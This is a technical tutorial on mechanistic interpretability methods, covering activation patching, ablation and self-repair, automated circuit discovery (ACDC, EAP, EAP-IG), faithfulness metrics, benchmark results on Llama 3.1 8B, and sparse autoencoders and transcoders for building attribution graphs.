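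Scaling a head's attention to a token is a gentler test than deleting it. Adding the natural logarithm of 2 to the first token's score doubles its weight relative to the others, so weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.67, 0.2 and 0.13. If the answer moves steadily towards B as a researcher increases a head's attention to the user's letter, this is better evidence that the head affects the answer than a single deletion would be.

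A researcher can also import the whole attention pattern A′ from another run while keeping the current run's values:

aᵢ = O Σⱼ A′ᵢⱼ vⱼ

If importing a head's attention pattern from one run into another restores C, the runs differed at least partly in where the head attended. Importing a pattern requires either prompts that line up token by token or two models run on the same prompt, as when Gupta and colleagues swapped attention between checkpoints.

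Another option is to remove a head's selectivity by replacing its attention pattern with equal weights on the current token and all earlier ones. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this to random sets of four, six or all eight heads in a layer to test whether a model's recovery from corrupted input depends on particular heads. Equal weights are not neutral for every head, because an attention-sink head that normally copies almost nothing would begin to add an average of the entire prompt.

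### How the altered prompt and the metric shape the result

Patching finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts, so a different altered prompt can produce a different list of heads. Comparing the planet question with and without a suggestion will find heads that detect whether the user has given an opinion. Comparing a prompt that suggests C with one that suggests B will miss those heads and find the ones that carry the letter.

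Zhang and Nanda tested versions of patching on a well-studied task for GPT-2 small, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had described a circuit for this task that included three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", patching with the logit difference as the metric found only one of these heads, but when they altered both names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method found all three.

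Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping words with adding random noise to the words' embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, patching feed-forward blocks after adding noise gave a clear peak for factual recall around layer 16, two to five times as high as with swapped words. Noise may exaggerate such results by disrupting the model more generally. The name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name on ordinary sentences, but with noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible because the altered prompt is still ordinary text.

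The choice of metric matters just as much. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes two heads that lower the correct name's score, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured probability. The correct name's average probability in the altered run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. This head lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of about 0.027. Measuring the logit difference avoids this limit because it has no minimum value.

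Probability also distorts the size of effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but it can show recovery even when a patch only damages the model. In the worked example above, a patch that damaged the model so badly that B and C became equally likely would move the difference from −1 to 0 and score a recovery of 0.25. Checking the two logits separately shows whether C's rose or B's only fell.

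### A current example: choosing between "them" and "her"

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, used these methods to find out how models choose a pronoun. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can continue with "them" or "her". If "her bike" replaces "her sister", "her" is much more natural. They generated 300 sentence openings of each kind and kept the "sister" openings for which the model chose the plural. They also altered the prompt by changing "and" to "with", which also makes the plural less likely. They studied Qwen3-1.7B in most detail and repeated the analysis on Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium.

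Copying activations from the altered prompt into the original one tested whether components were necessary for the behaviour. The measure was the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun. In Qwen3-1.7B, only attention layer 23 directly affected the output, and its heads 12 and 13 had the strongest effects. At the last position, these heads attend to the people the pronoun could refer to. Across prompts, the extra attention they gave to the second noun correlated with the plural's lead over the singular at 0.78 and 0.77.

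Dang and colleagues then patched the inputs to these heads separately. Replacing the query at the last position made no difference, but replacing the key or value at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of the plural. This suggests that the heads' queries are effectively the same in both sentences, and that the difference lies in the keys and values at "sister". Part of this effect is expected because the altered prompt changes the word "sister" itself. To trace the value further back, they used path patching, which pointed most strongly to head 9 of layer 17. This head attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but gives almost no weight to "sister" when "with" replaces "and".

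The evidence that the heads in layer 23 affect the pronoun is stronger than the evidence for what the head in layer 17 does. Dang and colleagues infer mainly from attention patterns that the layer 17 head helps form the plural, and they present this as a hypothesis. Using two altered prompts helps, because a head that only distinguished people from objects should not respond to a change from "and" to "with". Their metric is less helpful, because a fall in the probability of "them" could mean that the model switched to "her" or that the patch damaged its predictions generally. A logit difference between the two pronouns would separate these cases better. Their description of path patching is inconsistent. They first write that it restores the components after the patched one, which isolates a direct effect, but their list of steps restores the components before it.

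### When other components compensate

The most serious problem with ablation is that later components can make up for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the "John and Mary" task. Removing all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. That small drop would suggest that these heads barely matter, even though they do the most to write the answer. Eight backup heads had taken over, and their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

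*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same phenomenon with whole layers. When one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so could have taught it to compensate for missing parts. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the study's estimate that compensation replaces about 70% of a lost contribution, so ablation would reveal only about 30% of it.

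*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single heads on ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The paper found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

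Some of this repair is a side effect of arithmetic. The final rescaling divides the residual vector by a factor S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough indication. Rescaling matters less for a logit difference, which is usually much smaller than a single logit. If the difference were 3, the same rescaling would offset only 0.06. This may help explain why Ahmad and colleagues, who measured a difference between "true"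 and "false" answers, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling.

Another reason that removing a head can lower a logit by less than the head contributed is that later neurons normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 without any mechanism for detecting the removal.

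Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is how self-repair works in general. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, whether statements were true. In the Llama model, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for 53% of the total effect on the answer. They varied this neuron's dose λ and measured how much each later unit contributed to the answer. The contributions followed a straight line:

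E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with a negative slope γ contributes more as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 later units tested across the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend.

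This is good evidence that compensation can be present before any ablation, but it comes from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the share with negative slopes may not hold for other units. Gong and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with this evidence. The backup heads, which they describe as dormant, already contributed 0.57 in the undamaged model and contributed more as more name movers were removed.

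A small ablation effect does not prove that a component is unimportant, because other components can compensate for its loss. To find the heads that compensate, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of important heads. They then rank the candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. This ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method requires knowing which heads to remove first, and on Llama 3.1 8B it would take about 2,000 runs per prompt.

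The evidence for the method is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 11 of 12 tests on other groups of heads and prompts, its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

### Controls for a causal claim

Removing almost any set of heads does some damage, so researchers usually compare the result with the effect of removing random sets of the same size, preferably from similar layers. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight heads they had ranked highest at their normal outputs to prevent them from compensating. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing those sets did not reveal the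 backups, which rules out the explanation that any equally severe damage would reveal them.

Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect is more than two standard deviations from the average. If the effects in Llama 3.1 8B were only normally distributed noise, about 47 of its 1,024 heads would still pass by chance. Measuring the selected heads again on held-out prompts shows which effects persist.

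*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching states that should not affect the behaviour. If patching an unrelated position restores the answer just as well as patching the chosen head, the original claim fails. Testing on unrelated text is also useful, because if removing a set of heads ruins the model's predictions everywhere, the result is little evidence about one behaviour.

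Even a result that passes all these checks applies only to the kind of prompt the researcher tested. Patching on planet questions that contain "I think the answer is B" can establish which heads carry that suggestion. A researcher would have to repeat the test with other subjects and kinds of cue before claiming that the same heads cause caving in general.

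## Finding a circuit and measuring how much it explains

Patching can show that one head matters, but caving on the planet question may depend on many heads and feed-forward blocks and the connections between them. To find the whole set, researchers treat the model as a graph and search for a small part of it that produces the same behaviour.

### The model as a graph

The graph's nodes are the token embedding, every attention head, every feed-forward block and the final scoring step. Each node receives, through the residual stream, the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. An edge is one earlier node's contribution to the sum that one later node receives, and path patching changes a single edge.

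A head has three edges from each earlier node, one each for its query, key and value. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer l (counting from 0) has 1 + 33l nodes before it, namely the embedding and 33 components for each earlier layer. Added up over the 32 layers, this makes 16,400. The heads of a layer have 96 inputs between them, the feed-forward block also receives the 32 heads of its own layer, and the scoring step receives all 1,057 terms of the final sum:

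96 × 16,400 + (16,400 + 32 × 32) + 1,057 = 1,592,881

The same rule gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small, matching the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The Llama count includes separate key and value inputs for each of the four heads in a group, although those heads share key and value weights. Counting one key input and one value input per group would give 805,681.

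Patching every edge of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 prompts would take about 159 million passes, more than 1,500 times as many as patching every head, and would still only test edges one at a time. Testing every combination is infeasible because the graph's 1,592,881 edges have 2^1,592,881 subsets.

### From testing edges to estimating them

Every method below needs pairs of original and altered prompts, and a metric such as the logit difference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit, identifies the work of building these pairs as the main practical reason circuit discovery has largely been limited to a few standard tasks.

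Conmy and colleagues introduced Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) in 2023. The algorithm starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge it substitutes the value from the altered run, and it removes the edge if the metric changes by less than a chosen threshold. The search is greedy, so it never reconsiders a removal. This helps when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting them one at a time would miss both, but once ACDC has removed one, the other becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. Which one stays depends on the order of the search.

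ACDC needs a new forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Let z_u and z′_u be the outputs of the sending node u on the original and altered prompts, and let L be the metric with its sign reversed. The score of the edge from u to v is

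score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇ᵥL

The gradient ∇ᵥL is the rate at which L changes with the input to v on the original prompt. Multiplying it by the difference between the two outputs estimates the effect of patching, assuming the rate stays constant between the original and altered values. A forward pass on the altered prompt gives every z′_u, and a forward and a backward pass on the original prompt give every z_u and every gradient. These three passes are enough to score all 1.6 million edges for one pair of prompts. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

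Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC on three tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better on two tasks, and ACDC on the third. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, EAP's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. EAP could apparently pick out important edges without measuring their importance well. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

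EAP can give an edge a score of 0 even when patching it changes the output. Suppose a component's activation a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the output is min(a, 1), which rises with a up to 1 and is flat from there on. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 3 × 0 = 0.

Hanna and colleagues repaired this with integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input tokens. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points on the way from the altered input z′ to the original input z:

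score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL( z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) ),  k = 1, …, m

In the toy example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, so the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the true effect. The estimate is exact only with very many points. With the five points that Hanna and colleagues use, a takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, which is still much closer to the true effect than 0.

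In a real model, the blending takes place in the token embeddings, so one set of m gradient computations serves every edge. Activations deeper in the network may not move in a straight line even though the input does, so the fix is less exact than in the example. However, it makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some researchers use to measure the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after patching. On the unpatched original prompt this distance is zero, its minimum, so all the gradients are zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

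Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The methods differed most clearly on verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". EAP underrated the edge from the embedding to the first feed-forward block, and its circuits of fewer than 1,000 edges failed completely. EAP-IG found that edge. On the "John and Mary" task, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly passed 80%.

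### Faithfulness, completeness and size

To test a circuit C, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt but feeds altered values through every edge outside C. Let i_uv be 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The input to node v is then

Σᵤ [ i_uv z_u + (1 − i_uv) z′_u ]

Here z_u is the output node u computes during this run. If u receives altered values, z_u reflects them, so a late head can't pass on a clean result that the circuit never computed.

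Write m(C) for the metric in this run, m(N) for the metric of the full model on the original prompt, and m(∅) for the metric when every edge carries altered values, which amounts to running the altered prompt. Faithfulness is the recovery formula from activation patching, applied to a set of edges:

faithfulness(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

In the earlier patching example, the logit difference was 3 on the original planet prompt and −1 on the altered one. If a circuit alone gives 2.4, its faithfulness is (2.4 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.85.

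Completeness comes from the opposite intervention, which alters the circuit's edges and leaves the rest of the model intact:

completeness(C) = 1 − ( m(N∖C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

If the difference falls to −0.6, a tenth of the behaviour remains without the circuit and completeness is 0.9. A low value means the rest of the model can produce the behaviour in another way. Hanna and colleagues instead call a circuit complete if it contains every important component, including those that work against the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested for this on the "John and Mary" task by applying the same random ablations to the circuit and the model and checking that the two still behaved alike. This test takes a lot of computation, and there is no obvious way to choose the ablations.

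A larger circuit is usually more faithful but harder to read, and the full model has a faithfulness of 1. Researchers therefore build circuits of increasing size from the ranked edges and stop at the smallest one that passes a faithfulness threshold. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 when none of those was faithful enough. They aimed for 85% faithfulness with 1% to 2% of the edges. Before each test, they removed dead ends, such as heads that can only pass on altered values because they have no incoming edges in the circuit.

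The 85% threshold is a convention that other researchers have since adopted. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) uses binary search to look for the smallest circuit above the threshold, halving the range of possible sizes at each step. This takes fewer runs but assumes that faithfulness rises steadily with circuit size. Faithfulness may instead fall as edges are added, because some edges lower the score of the right answer.

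Choosing edges by signed score instead of absolute score would leave out edges that reduce performance. The circuit would then perform better on the task, but it would be a worse description of the model.

### A worked case: people and things

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, July 2026) follows this procedure from start to finish. It examines how GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, a person is likely after "The victim was examined by the", but the model may predict a thing after "The victim was blinded by the".

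They generated 20,000 pairs of such openings and had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether each opening was plausible, which left 16,305 pairs. In 9,532 of these, the noun and verb were single tokens in all four models, so the tokens of the two prompts lined up. Because no single word is the right answer, the metric is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things.

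For each model, Punzo and colleagues kept the pairs on which this difference was positive for the original prompt and negative for the altered one. About half the pairs met this condition (4,734 for Llama 3.2 3B). They ran EAP-IG on 500 pairs with a clear contrast, ranked the edges, and tested circuits of increasing size until one reached 85% faithfulness. They used the remaining pairs for evaluation.

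Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges, and the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful, so size alone does not explain the circuits' faithfulness. The circuits also overlapped heavily when Punzo and colleagues repeated the search on two more samples.

They then altered only the highest-ranked edges. Altering just 20 brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, while altering other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. A new search that excluded the circuit's edges found no strong backup circuit. This is good evidence that the 20 edges are necessary, but part of the result follows from the experiment's design. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the embedding to the first feed-forward block and carries the verb. The verb is the only word that differs between the prompts, so altering this edge is close to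 changing the prompt itself.

The first feed-forward block contributed little directly to the output. Later feed-forward blocks did the most to favour people over things. The attention patterns of the most important heads looked nearly the same on both prompts, which suggests the difference lay in what the heads copied.

### How the methods rank on Llama 3.1 8B

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which gives all methods the same tasks, models and metrics. Llama 3.1 8B is the largest of its four models. To avoid relying on one arbitrary circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness f at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and approximates two areas. With Cₖ for the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, these are

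CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk  and  CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

The circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0, which means that circuits of every size behave like the model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do well on the task, even if they do better than the model.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported results on the benchmark's private test set that November, after a competition that drew three teams to the circuit track. Their CMD scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where lower is better, were:

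| | "John and Mary" | Arithmetic | Questions about colours | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Competition entry by Nikankin and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

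The methods now perform about equally on the first two tasks. The last three tasks are four-option multiple-choice questions, and the science questions are very close in form to the planet question. On these three tasks, the circuits match the model much less closely, and plain EAP does at least as well as either version of its successor.

CPR ranks the methods differently. EAP-IG with blended inputs beats EAP on all five tasks, and on "John and Mary" it scores 2.08 against 0.85. A score of 2.08 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, more than double the model's preference for the right name. Such circuits may be useful for improving performance, but explaining why Llama stops giving a correct answer requires a circuit that behaves as Llama does, so CMD is the better metric for that purpose.

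Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also fixed the share of edges with positive scores and chose the final set by integer programming instead of greedily. This gave some of the best CMD scores on the smaller models. The method did poorly on colour questions in Llama, perhaps partly because that task has only 110 training prompts. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several methods and had the best CPR scores on GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but Arad and colleagues list no Llama results for this approach. A later method, RelP, changes how gradients pass through the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD score on three of the five Llama tasks and the second-best on the other two. That comparison used the benchmark's original results, not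 the competition entries.

### When the estimates mislead

All these rankings begin with gradients, so it matters when gradients go wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error to its source. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that patching makes to it, and M the metric. The true effect of the patch is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

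Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, ∇M · δ. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of M and describes how the gradient changes as the activation a changes. If H is large in the direction of the patch, the linear approximation estimates the patch's effect poorly.

Earlier corrections looked at the curvature of the patched component alone. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Most of the error therefore arises in the later layers, as they respond to the patch. Their correction adds the term ½ δᵀHδ, which a second backward pass can supply without ever writing out H. They also turn this term into a reliability score:

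R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

Suppose the first-order estimate is 0.5 and the correction is −0.3. The corrected estimate is then 0.2, and R is 0.6, so the first-order estimate could be far off. In Pythia-410M, another small research model, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

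The correction can also overshoot when the patch is large. On the "John and Mary" task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects, was:

| | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
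|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Continuing a year with a later one | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well on two tasks but barely works on factual recall. For that task, Zhang and Wang altered the prompt by replacing one token with a random one, which may change the activations too much for this kind of expansion to be accurate.

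A better estimate can change which heads enter a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th, and its R of 1.32 would have flagged it.

The diagnosis is more convincing than the practical case for the correction. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the correction, and computing R already requires the second-order term. Patching a head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so it looks like the simpler check for a short list of doubtful heads. The correction also scores components, not edges, so it does not directly fix a ranking of 1.6 million edges.

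### What a faithful circuit leaves open

The ranking is based on estimates, so the evidence for a circuit comes from the interventions that follow. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, lists these interventions as optional, but without them a circuit is only a set of edges with high scores. The interventions themselves show only that these edges are enough to reproduce most of a behaviour on the tested prompts.

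Researchers can find a circuit without understanding how it works. The smallest share of edges used by any circuit in the animacy study was 1.74%, which would be almost 28,000 connections in Llama 3.1 8B. Punzo and colleagues call their account of what the central components do preliminary. Benchmarks such as MIB test only whether a method finds the right components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that there are hardly any tests for explanations of what those components do.

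A task may have more than one faithful circuit. Suppose three heads add 3, 1 and −1 to the lead of the right answer, and altering a head reduces its contribution to zero. The full model's lead is 3. A circuit with only the first head also gives 3, so its faithfulness is 1, the same as that of a circuit with all three. If fine-tuning later strengthened the head that works against the right answer, the behaviour would change through a component that the smaller circuit leaves out. Hanna and colleagues warn that one of their own circuits may have missed important heads with a negative effect. EAP-IG with the Kullback–Leibler metric found this circuit on a task of naming categories, such as "gems" for diamonds. It was fully faithful, although circuits based on true patching effects did not perform as well.

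The animacy study also shows how a circuit can fail on new inputs. Punzo and colleagues tested their circuits on passive sentences from BLiMP, a collection of English grammar tests. In one version the continuations were the same common nouns as before, and in the other they were named people and things. The percentages of correct choices were:

| | New sentences, full model | New sentences, circuit | New sentences and names, full model | New sentences and names, circuit |
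|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 | 95 | 86 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 | 91 | 94 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 | 70 | 84 | 47 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84 | 33 | 94 | 52 |

When only the sentences changed, the circuits of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 3B did slightly better than the full models, but Qwen's much smaller circuit failed. When the continuations changed too, every circuit did far worse than its full model. The models could still do the task, so they must have relied on edges outside the circuits. Punzo and colleagues list the same faithfulness values for both versions, from 0.86 to 0.92, although the accuracies differ enormously, so accuracy is the safer measure here.

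Whether a circuit carries over can also depend on what the researcher uses it for. Lasy and colleagues searched GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, for circuits behind its word-for-word repetition of training text. They found the circuits using Wikipedia passages, then tested them on computer code, emails and web pages. Interventions that stopped the repetition worked in all these domains, while the success of those that caused it depended more on the kind of text.

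The choice of prompts also limits what a circuit can explain. Punzo and colleagues discarded every pair on which a model failed, about half of the total, so their circuits describe how the models succeed and can't explain the failures. Similarly, a circuit found using only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B caves might reproduce the caving almost perfectly, but finding out why the model sometimes keeps its answer would still require a separate test on the other questions.

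## Neurons, sparse features and transcoders as the units of a circuit

A circuit made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks shows which large parts of a model matter for a task. But each feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and a circuit that includes the whole block doesn't show which of them matter. Researchers therefore also use smaller units, either the model's own neurons or features that a second network learns from the model's activations.

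### Why heads and blocks can be too coarse

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe three neurons in layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: one linked to Texas, one linked to naming a capital city, and one that matters when two numbers add up to a number ending in 1. A circuit made of whole blocks would include the same node for all three, so tasks that use different neurons could seem to share a mechanism. Whole attention heads raise the same problem when they mix several functions.

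Single neurons may still be hard to read. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 13,476 of layer 30 takes positive values at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative values on plural words in German and Ukrainian. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adopts. Under this hypothesis, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

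A vector with two coordinates can represent three concepts in this way if each concept has its own direction:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first coordinate changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. But a researcher can still identify a concept that is active alone by taking the dot product of the vector with each direction. If only the first concept is active, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0. This works less well when several concepts are active at once. If the first two are both active at full strength, their readings each fall to 0.5.

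### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from a large number of recorded activations. For an activation vector x, it computes feature activations f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = g( W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The function g sets negative values to zero in the simplest version. W_enc, W_dec and the two b vectors are trained weights, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

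‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Llama Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues used its SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs, in the version with eight features per activation dimension. Each SAE has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 features, so the 96 SAEs, three in each of 32 layers, have about 3.1 million features in total. Their encoder and decoder matrices hold about 26 billion weights, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 8B itself.

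### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. Following a feature through the next feed-forward block is harder, because the block is non-linear and the feature's effect depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the block. It takes the block's input x and learns to predict the block's output y:

a = φ(W_enc x),  ŷ = W_dec a

Here φ sets most activations to zero. Each active feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the output, so a researcher can add up the contributions directly.

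In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and every later one. With l for the layer, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

aˡ = JumpReLU( W_encˡ xˡ )

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Keeping only the term k = l gives a per-layer transcoder. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty:

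Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh( c ‖W_dec,ᵢˡ‖ aᵢˡ )

The norm is taken over all the feature's output vectors together, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, making a strongly active feature even stronger barely increases the penalty, so the penalty is roughly a count of active features.

Cross-layer features shorten the description of a circuit when a model strengthens the same concept over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. But the per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the CLT did not show. If the original model works that way too, the shorter description is less accurate.

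Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, and an average of 88 were active per token. They tested it on prompts that the original model got right with no more than 80% confidence. When they replaced every feed-forward block with the CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of these prompts. Even so, a substitute with this error rate needs correcting before anyone can use it to explain a particular answer.

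### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph applies this correction for one prompt and then traces influence between features. Ameisen and colleagues built one for Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=".

They first replace the feed-forward blocks with the CLT. At every layer and position they add an error term, the block's true output minus the CLT's prediction, so that the modified model exactly reproduces the original activations and output on this prompt. The error terms are unexplained, so they enter the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

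They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values from the original run. After that, the only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to a feature t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s, which can be features, token embeddings or error terms. For a source feature, the edge has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} adds up every direct path from s to t, through the residual stream and through heads with fixed attention. Suppose one feature has activation 2 and weight 0.3, another has activation 1 and weight −0.2, and an error term contributes 0.1. The input to t is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. If t's threshold is 0.4, it becomes active at 0.5.

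The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a feature supplies 0.1 of the output's input directly, and half the input of another feature that supplies 0.6 of it, its total influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

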